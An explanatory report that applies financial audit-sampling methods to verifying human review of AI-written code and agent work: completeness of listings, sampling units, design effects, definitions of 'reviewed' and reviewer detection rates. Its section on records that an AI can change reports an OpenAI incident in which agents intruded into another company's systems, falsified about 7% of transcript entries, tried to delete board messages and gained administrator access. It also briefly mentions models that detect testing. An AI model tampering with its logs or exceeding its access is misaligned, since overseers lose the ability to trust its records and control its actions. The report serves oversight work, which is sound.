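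Changing a query can greatly change a listing. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the agents' intrusion into another company's systems. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. It returned 1,196 transcripts, about four times as many.

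Testing a listing item by item is expensive for a company that reports every quarter, and the standards allow the auditor to test controls over the listing instead. The imaginary company could set its code system to refuse any merge until the author has stated whether an AI system wrote part of the change. An outsider would check whether the setting was on throughout the quarter, who could switch it off, and whether the query picked up every change marked "yes". Authors can still give the wrong answer, so the outsider would also need to test some of the changes marked "no".

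Completeness affects the review control as well as the published percentage. Under PCAOB guidance, a control that depends on a system-generated report can be only as effective as the data in that report allows. If managers use a weekly list of unreviewed changes to remind reviewers, they won't follow up on changes missing from the list.

### No double entry for AI work

Financial auditors get a lot of help from double-entry bookkeeping, in which a company records each transaction in two places. A sale on credit increases both the company's revenue and the amount that customers owe it. When the customer pays, the company's bank keeps its own record of the payment. If a clerk forgot to enter the sale, the payment has no sale to match. A company can still omit both halves of an entry, but the auditor has totals that should agree.

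AI work usually has no equivalent of the second entry in double-entry bookkeeping. When an agent sends an email or edits a file, no other account has to change by the same amount, so omitting the action from the list creates no imbalance. A provider's bill resembles a bank statement, but it measures how much text a model processed, and the same amount of text can produce very different numbers of finished pieces of work.

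Code is a partial exception. An outsider can take the shared program as it stood at the start of July, apply every recorded change from the quarter in order, and compare the result with the program at the end of September. The two should match, just as an opening bank balance plus receipts minus payments should equal the closing balance. Any difference points to a change that is missing from the record. The outsider has to do this for every project, and the comparison will miss an unrecorded change that someone reversed before the quarter ended.

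This method can show that a list of all code changes is complete, but not which changes an AI system wrote. A company that uses AI for most of its code therefore has another reason to report review coverage for all its changes.

Emails, customer chats and data reports have no closing balance, so the outsider has to check the list against the records of whatever system carried out the action, such as the mail server's log of sent messages. This works best if each agent has its own account. If an agent sends email through an employee's account, the log will look the same whichever of them wrote the message.

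### Records that an AI system can change

Companies try not to let the person who handles cash also keep the cash records, because that person could steal money and hide the theft. An AI agent that can write to its own log creates a similar problem, because it may delete or overwrite entries by accident or to make its work look better.

In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All of these cases were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but note that successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

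Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board. The investigators saw none of these attempts succeed and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board's contents, but could not rule it out. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to the relevant computers by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July.

Deleted messages would also have weakened the test of the transcripts. The investigators drew their 100 messages from OpenAI's copy of the board, so a message that an agent had already deleted could not be selected. Their percentages measure only how well the transcripts covered the surviving messages. Any test that compares two records has this weakness if the same AI system can alter both.

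A company can reduce the problem by comparing its listing with a record that its AI systems cannot write to. The provider's billing record will usually qualify. A gateway log qualifies only if the agents' accounts have no permission to change or delete entries. An outsider can check this by reading the permission settings and then using an account with the same permissions as an agent to try to delete a test entry.

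Git, a widely used system for storing code, offers some protection because it calculates the identifier of each saved change partly from the identifier of the one before it. If someone removes an old change, this alters all the later identifiers, and anyone who kept the originals can detect it. The imaginary company could send an outsider the latest identifier for each project at the end of every month. The outsider could then check in October that nobody had rewritten the record for July.

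An outsider who uses AI to do the checking also needs to test whether the AI's work is complete. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Someone who asks an AI system to match 50,000 changes against a gateway log should count how many changes and log entries the system processed, and compare both counts with the numbers supplied.

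## The sampling unit: what is counted as one item

Suppose the imaginary company now has a complete list of its AI work for the quarter. An outsider still has to decide what to count as one item. If an AI agent takes 100 actions to produce a single code change that edits six files, the outsider could count the change as one item, the files as six or the actions as 100.

Under paragraph 5(f) of ISA 530, the auditor can choose any individual item in the population as the sampling unit. The examples in IAASA's text range from a cheque listed on a deposit slip to a single unit of money.

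The auditor has to define the sampling unit before selecting a sample. Paragraph 8 requires a selection method that gives every unit a chance of selection, and nobody can check this without knowing what the units are. The chances can also differ without the auditor noticing. Suppose an auditor wants to sample invoices but selects from a list with one row for each product sold. An invoice for ten products has ten rows, so it is about ten times as likely to be selected as an invoice for one product. The auditor's conclusion about invoices would mostly reflect the long ones.

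A deviation rate is the number of units that fail divided by the number tested, so it has no meaning until the auditor defines the unit. According to IAASA's text, the sample rate in a test of controls is also the projected rate for the whole population. Any confusion about the unit therefore directly affects the conclusion.

### A voucher or the invoices on it

The AICPA's 1992 guide illustrates the choice with vouchers, the internal forms on which a company authorises payments. If the company requires one authorised signature on each voucher, the unit can be the voucher. If a voucher covers several invoices and the company requires authorisation for each, the unit can be the line on the voucher that represents a single invoice.

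Suppose an auditor examines 100 vouchers that pay five invoices each, and finds that 20 of the 500 invoices lack authorisation. The deviation rate is 4% of invoices. If the 20 invoices are all on the same four vouchers, 4% of vouchers contain a failure, but if they are on 20 different vouchers, 20% do. An auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% would react very differently to 4% and 20%, and could choose the more convenient figure if the unit had not been fixed in advance. Here the company's rule requires authorisation for each invoice, so the unit is the invoice and the rate is 4%.

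Researchers who study AI agents have the same choice. *ReflectPO* (2026) used an AI judge to look for errors in a small language model's work on two sets of multi-step tasks, and measured both the share of runs that contained an error and the share of individual steps that were wrong. About 79% of runs contained at least one error on one set of tasks and 96% on the other. A run counts towards these percentages even if only one of its 50 steps was wrong, so they do not mean that most steps were wrong.

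The AICPA guide also suggests that the invoice line may be a more efficient sampling unit than the whole invoice when either suits the objective. An auditor who tests the prices on invoices of up to ten lines has to check every line of each selected invoice if the unit is the invoice, but only the selected line if the unit is the line.

How a company files its documents can also limit the choice of sampling unit. Some systems let an auditor trace a voucher to its purchase order but not the reverse, so the auditor could not complete a test that starts from purchase orders. Similarly, if each code change links to the agent run that produced it but runs don't link to changes, an outsider would have to start from the changes.

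### Selecting by the dollar

In monetary unit sampling, the sampling unit is a single unit of money. The AICPA's guide compares each dollar to a hook that snags the invoice or balance containing it. The auditor then examines the whole invoice or balance, which the guide calls the *logical unit*.

To make the selection, the auditor adds up the items in order and picks dollars at a fixed interval. In the guide's example, the interval is $5,000 and the auditor starts from 2,000, a random number between 1 and 5,000. The auditor then examines the items that contain the 2,000th dollar, the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on. Suppose the first four invoices are as follows.

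| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it covers | Selected dollars | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,500 | 1 to 1,500 | None | 30% |
| B | $4,000 | 1,501 to 5,500 | 2,000th | 80% |
| C | $500 | 5,501 to 6,000 | None | 10% |
| D | $12,000 | 6,001 to 18,000 | 7,000th, 12,000th, 17,000th | 100% |

Every dollar has the same chance of selection, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected, and any invoice of $5,000 or more is certain to be. Invoice D contains three selected dollars, but the auditor examines and counts it only once.

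Auditors can also use this method to test a control. In an ordinary test of controls, every deviation has equal weight whatever the size of the payment, as the AICPA's 1983 edition explains. An auditor who selects by the dollar instead estimates what share of the money went out in payments that lacked approval. That share could be far more than 5% even if only 5% of payments lacked approval.

The method works poorly for items whose recorded amount is too low. In this example, an invoice recorded at $100 that should have been $10,000 has only a 2% chance of being selected. An item recorded at zero has no chance at all, so the AICPA tells auditors to test zero balances separately if they matter.

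### What could play the part of money

An outsider who samples AI work would also like to pick important items more often, such as a change to a password check rather than a change to a button's colour. Accountants can do this because every invoice has a recorded amount before anyone examines it, the amounts add up to a meaningful total, and a dollar is worth the same on every invoice. No measure of AI work has all three properties.

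*Access rights* are one candidate for the sampling unit. A company's systems usually record what each agent may read, change or delete, so an outsider can find this out before selecting any items. But access rights can't be added together meaningfully, because no number of permissions to read the canteen menu is equivalent to one permission to delete the customer database.

The *number of people affected* can be summed, but the company may not know it until much later. The number is also the same whether 1,000 people see a crooked button or lose their savings.

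*Reversibility* matters because a company can often repair a reversible mistake that a reviewer finds late. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 randomly selected tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is one use of a tool by an AI system, such as running a program or sending a message. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. An outsider could examine those more closely, but couldn't use a yes-or-no label to rank the other 99.2%.

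Anthropic also had Claude give each tool call a combined risk score from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions with each other, not as precise measurements. Monetary unit sampling would need more precision, because it would make an action with a score of 6 three times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 2. It would also produce a conclusion in "points of risk", which few readers could interpret.

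Scores can also be too low, which causes the same problem as understated recorded amounts. If Claude or anyone else mistakes a dangerous change for a trivial one, that change is less likely to be selected. For a company worried about AI-written code, dangerous changes that look harmless may be the most important kind to find.

To agree on a measure, people would have to agree on how many minor failures are as bad as one serious failure. Accountants rarely face this question because they can add up amounts of money. Until then, a company can sort its AI work into strata by access rights and reversibility and report on each separately. It would have to judge which work is more serious, but not how much more serious it is.

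### Three tests for a good unit

The AICPA tells auditors to define the unit in light of the control they are testing. Combined with the rules on populations and listings, this suggests three tests for a unit of AI work:

- **The control operates on it.** People either perform the review or omit it for each unit, so the outsider can give a yes-or-no answer for every unit selected.
- **The listing identifies it.** Each unit appears once, and two people would agree on where it begins and ends.
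- **The report states its conclusion in it.** A company that reviews whole agent runs should not report the number of "actions reviewed".

The results depend on how a company reviews its AI's work and keeps its records.

| Possible unit | Does the control operate on it? | Does the listing identify it? | Does it suit the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Yes, if a person must approve each change | Usually, since many code systems number changes | Yes, for claims about software |
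| Agent run | Yes, if a person reads the record of the whole run | Only with a rule for where a run starts and ends | Yes, for claims about tasks given to agents |
| Tool call | Only if a person approves each action | Yes, if the log records every call | Only for claims about individual actions |
| Conversation | Yes, if a person reads all of it | Only with a rule for when a conversation ends | Yes, for claims about customer service |

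The *code change* is the best unit for the imaginary company because its policy, list and public claim all concern code changes. The company should specify that this means the merged version, since engineers sometimes edit a change after a reviewer has seen it.

An *agent run* is harder to define because an agent may stop to ask a question and continue the next day, or start other agents to help it. The company could define a run as all the work that follows from one person's instruction until the agent reports that it has finished, including the work of any helpers. Without such a rule, one engineer might count a job as a single run and another might count it as 20.

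Sometimes the available records make it impossible to use the run as the sampling unit. Anthropic had no reliable way to link the separate requests from a customer's software into sessions, so it used the tool call as its unit for that part of the study. It could link the requests in Claude Code, its own coding agent, so it examined whole sessions there.

A *tool call* passes the control test under Claude Code's default settings, which require the user to approve each action, but fails if the user switches on automatic approval. Even a user who approves each action may miss a problem that involves several. For example, copying a customer file and sending an email can each look ordinary, although together they leak the file.

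An outsider could also select tool calls at random and examine the whole run that contains each one. A run with 100 calls would then be about 20 times as likely to be selected as a run with five. Anthropic notes a similar effect in its sample, where agents that make many calls in sequence are overrepresented. Such a sample is suitable for conclusions about the volume of agent activity, but misleading for conclusions about the share of runs with a given feature.

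The right sampling unit for customer service depends on when people check the AI's replies. The unit is the reply if an employee approves each one before it goes out, and the conversation if a supervisor reads finished exchanges. A supervisor who reads the whole conversation can notice that the ninth reply contradicts the second. A company that does both has two controls and should report a figure for each.

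When a unit fails one of the tests, the company can change the control, the listing or the claim. Rewording the claim usually takes the least work.

### Why 1,000 actions can count as 92

Suppose an outsider chooses the single action as the unit, picks ten agent runs at random and examines all 100 actions in each. The resulting 1,000 actions are not 1,000 independent tests, because actions in the same run tend to resemble one another.

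In block selection, an auditor picks a run of neighbouring items. According to IAASA's text, auditors cannot ordinarily use this method for audit sampling, because items in a sequence are often similar to each other and different from items elsewhere. The AICPA gives the example of an auditor who tests every voucher from three days of the year. The auditor has only three sampling units out of 250 business days, however many vouchers those days contain.

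Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. This is the variance of an estimate under the selection method actually used, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives an approximation that goes back to a 1965 work by Kish:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

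Here m is the number of items in each group, or *cluster*, and ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variation that comes from differences between clusters. When ρ is 0, actions in the same run are no more alike than actions in different runs, and when ρ is 1, all the actions in a run have the same result.

With 100 actions in each run and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 1,000 actions therefore carry about as much information as 92 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 10.9). The outsider would learn more by spreading the same number of actions over more runs.

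| Runs | Actions examined in each | Design effect if ρ is 0.1 | Equivalent independent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Longer runs would hardly help. When ρ is 0.1, a run of any length gives at most as much information as ten independent actions (1 divided by ρ), so ten runs give at most as much as 100.

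Ignoring the design effect makes a result look much more precise than it is. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 actions lacked approval, a deviation rate of 5%. If the actions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 6.5%. A method that performed well in Anglin's simulations, which adjusts for both the design effect and the small number of clusters, gives an interval from about 2% to 13%. An auditor with a tolerable rate of 10% might rely on the control given the first interval but not the second.

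### How alike the actions in a run are

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and the outsider should estimate ρ from the data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individuals, put each of 120 prompts to four models five times, producing 2,400 responses. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the responses were worth about 407 independent ones. The study covered answers to prompts, so this correlation may not apply to agents' actions.

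Faults probably cluster within runs, partly because agents repeat their mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reviewed descriptions of failed agent runs on three sets of tasks. It estimated that earlier mistakes seemed to lead to more of the same in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, although it cautions that judging individual steps is subjective.

One cause can also produce several faulty actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Faults could cluster even if none caused another, because some tasks are harder than others. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) notes that difficult tasks may produce more errors and have lower success rates.

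Missing approvals can cluster even more strongly than faults. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Nobody approves individual actions in such a session. If people approve every action in the other sessions, ρ is 1, and ten sessions provide ten observations, however many actions they contain. The session would then be a better unit than the action. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), on the statistics of testing AI models, also treats a perfectly correlated cluster as a single observation.

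An outsider can avoid the design effect by selecting individual actions at random from the complete list instead of selecting runs first. Actions in the same run may still be alike, but the sample no longer selects them in groups. The drawback is that the outsider may have to read much of a run to understand one action in it. Similarly, picking five reviewers and checking 40 code changes from each is less informative than picking 200 changes from the whole list, because one careless reviewer could account for a fifth of the sample.

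Random selection gives a sound estimate for the quarter, but for predicting the next quarter, thousands of changes checked by the same five reviewers are still evidence about only five people. Runs can also depend on each other. The agents in the OpenAI incident shared a message board, so one agent's discovery could influence many others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) raises the related possibility that if a model detects that it is being tested and responds with a single strategy, more tests may reveal little beyond that strategy.

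## What counts as reviewed, and what a review can miss

The outsider now has a complete list of code changes and a rule for what counts as one change. For each change they select, they must decide whether a person reviewed it. The code system's "reviewed" mark is not enough evidence, because a two-second click produces the same mark as an hour of careful reading.

### Defining a failure before testing

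Auditors define a deviation before they examine the first item. Under paragraph A6 of the explanatory material in IAASA's text of ISA 530, the auditor needs to understand clearly what a deviation is, so that the results include "all, and only," the conditions relevant to the purpose of the test. Paragraph A5 advises the auditor to consider what evidence the test will produce and what failures are possible.

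The word "only" excludes irrelevant problems from the count. For example, an auditor might write to customers to confirm that the debts in a company's books exist. If a customer sent a payment before the confirmation date and the company received it shortly after that date, the auditor does not count the difference as a misstatement. A payment credited to the wrong customer may not count either, because the total that customers owe is still right, although the error could matter elsewhere in the audit.

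An outsider who wants to know whether people review AI-written code would count it as a failure when someone approves a change without opening it, but not when a reviewer fails to suggest tidier code.

### Lost records, cancelled items and one-off failures

Sometimes the auditor cannot test a selected item, perhaps because the company has lost the paperwork. The auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence. If a customer does not answer a letter about a debt, for example, the auditor can look for a later payment and check which invoices it settled. If no suitable alternative works, paragraph 11 of ISA 530 requires the auditor to treat the item as a deviation. Under the PCAOB's slightly softer rule, the auditor should consider why the evidence is missing and should "ordinarily" count the item as a deviation.

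Counting a missing record as a deviation can change a result considerably. Suppose an outsider selects 200 code changes and finds four that nobody reviewed and ten whose review records are missing. Dropping the ten would give a deviation rate of 4 in 190, or about 2%. Counting them gives 14 in 200, or 7%. If missing records were dropped, a company could improve its result by losing them. Somebody may well have reviewed those ten changes, so the 7% is the share of sampled changes for which the company cannot show that a review took place.

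In a test of details, the PCAOB does not require the auditor to pursue missing items if treating all of them as misstated would leave the conclusion unchanged. Either way, the auditor considers whether the reasons the items are missing raise concerns about management's integrity or the risk of fraud.

The auditor replaces a properly cancelled item, such as the cheque described earlier, because the control never applied to it. An outsider should be careful not to replace a lost record in the same way, because replacing each untestable change with a testable one would remove the items that the rule on missing evidence is meant to count.

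Companies may also argue that a failure was a one-off. ISA 530 calls such a failure an *anomaly*, a deviation or misstatement that is demonstrably unrepresentative of the population. Paragraph 13 describes these cases as "extremely rare" and requires the auditor to do additional work to obtain a high degree of certainty that the failure does not affect the remaining items.

Suppose the imaginary company says that one change was merged without review because its review system crashed for two hours on 14 August. The outsider would confirm the crash from the server's records, check that it happened only once in the quarter, and examine every change merged in those two hours. If nine others were merged without review, the outsider would report all ten separately from the rate for the rest of the quarter. An explanation such as "the engineer was in a hurry" would not justify separate reporting,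 because that happens often.

The auditor also has to investigate the nature and cause of the deviations that count. If many of them share a feature, such as a location or time period, the auditor may extend the test to every item with that feature. If seven of eight unreviewed changes came from one team, the outsider would look at more of that team's work. The team may have misunderstood the policy or found a way around it.

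### Reviews that leave no record

According to the PCAOB, sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence. An auditor cannot select 60 payments and check whether a manager looked at each one if the manager wrote nothing down.

Some reviews of AI work leave no record. An engineer shows a colleague the screen, the colleague nods, and the engineer merges the change. The colleague may have spotted a serious fault, but an outsider who arrives a month later has nothing to inspect. The outsider could watch the team at work and describe what they saw, but could not calculate a coverage rate for the quarter. A company that wants to publish that rate therefore has to make its reviewers leave a record, even though the record doesn't improve the review.

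### A model definition

A definition for AI work has to cover who reviewed the item, what they opened, before which event, with what power to stop it, and what record shows this. The imaginary company could adopt the following wording:

> An engineer who neither wrote the change nor instructed the AI system opened every edited file, in the version the company merged, and approved the change before the merge. The code system would have blocked the merge without that approval, and its log shows who the engineer was, which files they opened and when.

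| Part of the definition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Who: an engineer who neither wrote the change nor instructed the AI system | The author's own check, or approval by another AI system |
| What they opened: every edited file, as merged | Reading only a summary, or approving a version that someone then edits |
| Before which event: the merge | Reading the change once customers already have it |
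| With what power: the system blocks an unapproved merge | Comments that the author can ignore |
| Shown by what record: a log of names, files and times | An engineer's recollection |

An engineer who gives instructions to an AI system usually reads what it produces, but the first part is still needed because people are poor judges of work they have just finished. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants completed two security-related programming tasks, with or without the AI assistant Copilot. They knew that the researchers would evaluate the security of their code. None of the programs was fully secure, yet most participants expressed confidence in theirs.

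On one task, only three participants without the assistant and one with it recognised that their code was insecure. On the other task, five without it and two with it did. The assistant had no statistically significant effect on these judgements, so people seem to have trouble checking their own work whether or not an AI system helped to write it. A company too small to have a second engineer can still report authors' checks, labelled as such.

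### Testing the definition on four cases

If an engineer opens all the files in a 600-line change and approves it four seconds later, the definition above would count this as a review. The definition therefore needs a minimum time based on the size of the change, such as one second per edited line, so that a one-word correction can still be approved quickly.

A minimum time can rule out reviews too short to have happened, but a long review may still be careless. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the length of their eye movements,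 which indicates how closely someone reads, was about the same with and without the label.

Reviewers' comments are another possible sign of attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines in changes that people had reviewed fell to 36% of their starting level for changes that used AI and to 46% for the others. The paper treats this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. Reviewers might also comment less because the code has improved or because automated tools now deal with small problems first. A company could publish its comment rate beside its coverage, but a low rate would not make a review count as a deviation.

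If an engineer reads a change two days after customers received it, that does not meet the definition of a review, because the engineer could no longer stop the change. A later review may still find a fault before it does much damage, but it is a different control, and the company should report it as a separate figure.

**A review by another AI system** also fails, because the claim is that people reviewed the work. The company can say what the AI system checked and what people checked. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) do this in the acknowledgements of *More Effort or a Different Model?*. They state that AI models coded the reviews in one part of their study and "no person checked these codes", and that in another part each of the three authors checked 30 of the 90 patches (proposed code fixes).

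Some policies require both an AI scan and a person's approval. If both are needed to affect the risk, the PCAOB would have an auditor treat them as a single procedure and evaluate deviations on that basis. A change missing either the scan or the approval would then be a deviation.

If the code system marks a change as reviewed but the log for the week of the review is lost, the outsider might find a backup, or an automatic email telling the author who approved the change and when. If these don't show what the reviewer opened, the change is a deviation.

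The choice of definition can matter more than anything the outsider finds. Suppose they select 200 of the 40,000 changes and find the following.

| Finding | Changes | Deviation rate if this row and those above count |
|---|---|---|
| No review marked | 10 | 5% |
| Approved in less than the minimum time | 8 | 9% |
| Reviewed only after release | 5 | 11.5% |
| Reviewed only by an AI system | 7 | 15% |
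| Marked as reviewed, but the record is lost | 3 | 16.5% |

The other 167 changes pass on every point. Coverage in the sample is 95% by the code system's mark and 83.5% by the full definition, although the engineers' work is the same under both. A company that waited for these results before defining "reviewed" could choose any figure in between.

### Sign-offs for work that nobody did

Someone can also falsify a record. On 24 June 2025 the PCAOB announced a settled order against Michael T. Studer, the auditor of JMU, the China-based company mentioned earlier. Auditors sign off each piece of work in the audit file to show who did it. Studer entered sign-offs for team members for work they had not done, including tests of journal entries.

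The audit left more than 96% of JMU's reported revenue untested. Studer relied on a contractor in China for significant parts of the audit. The contractor had never worked with the firm before and had dealt directly with Studer only once. The firm also issued its report without approval from an engagement quality reviewer, a second reviewer from outside the audit team. An inspector can find a missing approval by checking for it, but a false sign-off is harder to find because the file looks the same as if someone had done the work.

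The PCAOB permanently barred Studer, permanently revoked his firm's registration and imposed a joint fine of $20,000. Studer and the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The board had sanctioned them in 2012 for similar violations, and the 2025 penalties cover all the failures together, so the penalty for the false sign-offs alone is unknown.

Sign-off dates can mislead as well. In February 2025, the PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* censured another auditor, Heber Maughan, barred him from working for registered firms and fined him $10,000. According to the PCAOB, Maughan created and altered audit papers months after the deadline for completing the files, added misleading sign-off dates to some of them, and then gave the papers to inspectors without disclosing the changes.

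An outsider who tests the review of AI output should look for evidence beyond what reviewers entered by hand. If the code system records which files each person opens, the outsider can compare that log with the approvals. This comparison is especially useful where AI agents work through engineers' accounts, since an agent could approve a change under the name of an engineer who never saw it. The outsider can also ask a few reviewers to explain changes they recently approved.

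### Reviews that miss the fault

A review can meet every part of the definition and still miss a serious fault. A missing review, like a missing approval on a payment, does harm only if the item itself is faulty.

In the earlier example, if 1,000 faulty changes were spread evenly, about 50 of them would be among the 2,000 changes that nobody reviewed. The other 1,950 unreviewed changes would be deviations that did no harm. If reviewers caught half of the 950 faulty changes they saw, the other 475 would get through with valid review records. About 90% of the faults that reached the shared program would then have passed through a review, and a test for missing reviews would find none of them.

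This is a non-sampling risk, so reviewing more changes does not remove it. IAASA's text gives the similar example of an auditor who misinterprets the evidence. The outsider runs the same risk as the company's reviewers, since they may examine a false sign-off and still accept it.

According to the PCAOB, good planning, supervision and quality control can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level, and the audit risk formula in its sampling standard assumes that the risk is negligible. A company that uses people to check AI work should not assume the same without measuring how many of the errors its reviewers catch.

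### How often people catch AI errors

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight AI-written data analyses. None had professional experience in programming or data science, so they read plain-language explanations instead of the code. Virk and Liu made detection as likely as they reasonably could by warning participants in each task that the AI often makes mistakes, requiring them to restate the analysis method in their own words, and giving the best three a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

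The ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI was asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. The researchers repeated the exercise with 18 new participants and new AI answers. Eight of the nine who saw the explanation as a series of clear steps noticed the same flaw, compared with four of the nine who saw steps that also listed alternative methods.

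These groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little. The difference between four and eight out of nine still suggests that a reviewer's detection rate isn't fixed and depends heavily on how a company presents the work.

Programming experience does not guarantee that people will look for the right problems. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who used AI coding assistants, only 2 of 14 participants caught security problems that their task had not mentioned. Most had said that they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, yet none raised security in their first instructions to the assistant. The pattern held across levels of experience. However, these developers were writing software, and a reviewer whose only job is to find faults might do better.

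The rules of a review can also discourage people from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people carbon-emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures accepted more of them than participants who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference, and participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

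Many code review systems have a similar imbalance, since a reviewer can approve a change with one click but has to explain a rejection. A company could reduce this imbalance by letting reviewers reject a change with one click and leaving the author to work out what is wrong. That would slow authors down, especially if reviewers rejected a lot of sound work.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

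The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

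The other experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. The problem looks much smaller here partly because the 560 include every assessment made with AI support, whether or not the advice was wrong. The percentage therefore does not measure how often the experts resisted wrong advice, which a company would need to know about its reviewers.

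Some evidence is more favourable to human review. According to the review article *For the record*, people who checked medical notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. People can also be too suspicious. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy and members of the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

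*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's code, found no clear sign that weak review was letting extra faults through. Engineers followed their AI-labelled changes with a fix within seven days of merging 5.3 percentage points more often than they did for other changes. But they also followed them with new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were simply busier. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The study calls this result only suggestive, because its data did not show whether a fix repaired the earlier change, and a fault that nobody has noticed yet does not lead to a fix.

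The imaginary company cannot use any of these figures as its own detection rate. To measure that rate, it could plant known faults in some changes, send those changes through ordinary review and count how many of the faults reviewers catch. It would have to remove every planted fault before release. The planted faults should resemble the AI's real mistakes, because reviewers who find misspelt names may still miss a flaw in the logic.

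### What full coverage leaves behind

With a detection rate, the company can estimate how many faults get through:

Faults that get through = F × (1 − c × d)

Here F is the number of faulty changes, c is the review coverage and d is the share of faults that reviewers catch in the changes they review. The formula holds if faulty changes are as likely to go to a reviewer as any others and the company fixes every fault a reviewer finds. The results for 1,000 faulty changes are as follows.

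| Coverage | Reviewers catch 14% | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 888 | 600 | 280 |
| 95% | 867 | 525 | 145 |
| 100% | 860 | 500 | 100 |

The three detection rates are close to results in the experiments above: 2 of 14 developers, 5 of 10 professionals, and 8 of 9 with a clearer layout. At full coverage, the company could truthfully say that people had reviewed all of its AI-written code, but between 100 and 860 serious faults would remain.

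If reviewers catch half of the faults in the changes they read, raising coverage from 95% to 100% stops another 25 faults, while raising detection from 50% to 60% at 95% coverage stops another 95. To reach full coverage, reviewers would have to read 2,000 more changes. If they made time by hurrying through the other 38,000, detection could easily fall enough to cancel the gain. If detection fell to 47% at full coverage, 530 faults would get through, compared with 525 at 95% coverage and 50% detection.

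A second reviewer would help less than simple arithmetic suggests, because some faults are hard for everybody. Two people who each catch half of the faults would together catch 75% only if their misses were unrelated. Virk and Liu's participants all overlooked certain flaws, and an eleventh person of similar background would probably have missed them too.

### Software that checks every record

Auditors increasingly use software to analyse every transaction in an account instead of a sample. In its 2024 release on technology-assisted analysis, the PCAOB notes that some auditors use such analysis to test the details of all items in a population or to select items for investigation. Testing every item removes sampling risk, but the non-sampling risks remain.

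To test a review claim, software could check all 40,000 changes to see whether the approver was someone other than the author, the approval came before the merge, the log shows every file as opened, and the minimum time had passed. The company would get an exact count of the changes that fail these checks. The software could not determine whether an engineer understood the code, or check changes missing from the list.

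Software also flags items that somebody has to investigate. Until the 2024 amendments, PCAOB standards did not specify what an auditor should do about items flagged in a test of details that covered a whole population. The amendments set out considerations for investigating them. A company that scans every change learns very little if it leaves the 1,500 resulting warnings unread, even though it has examined its whole population.

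AI systems can also look for faults in the work itself. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which people have to deal with. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used one AI model to find errors in published AI papers and a second to remove false alarms. People confirmed 263 of 316 reported errors.

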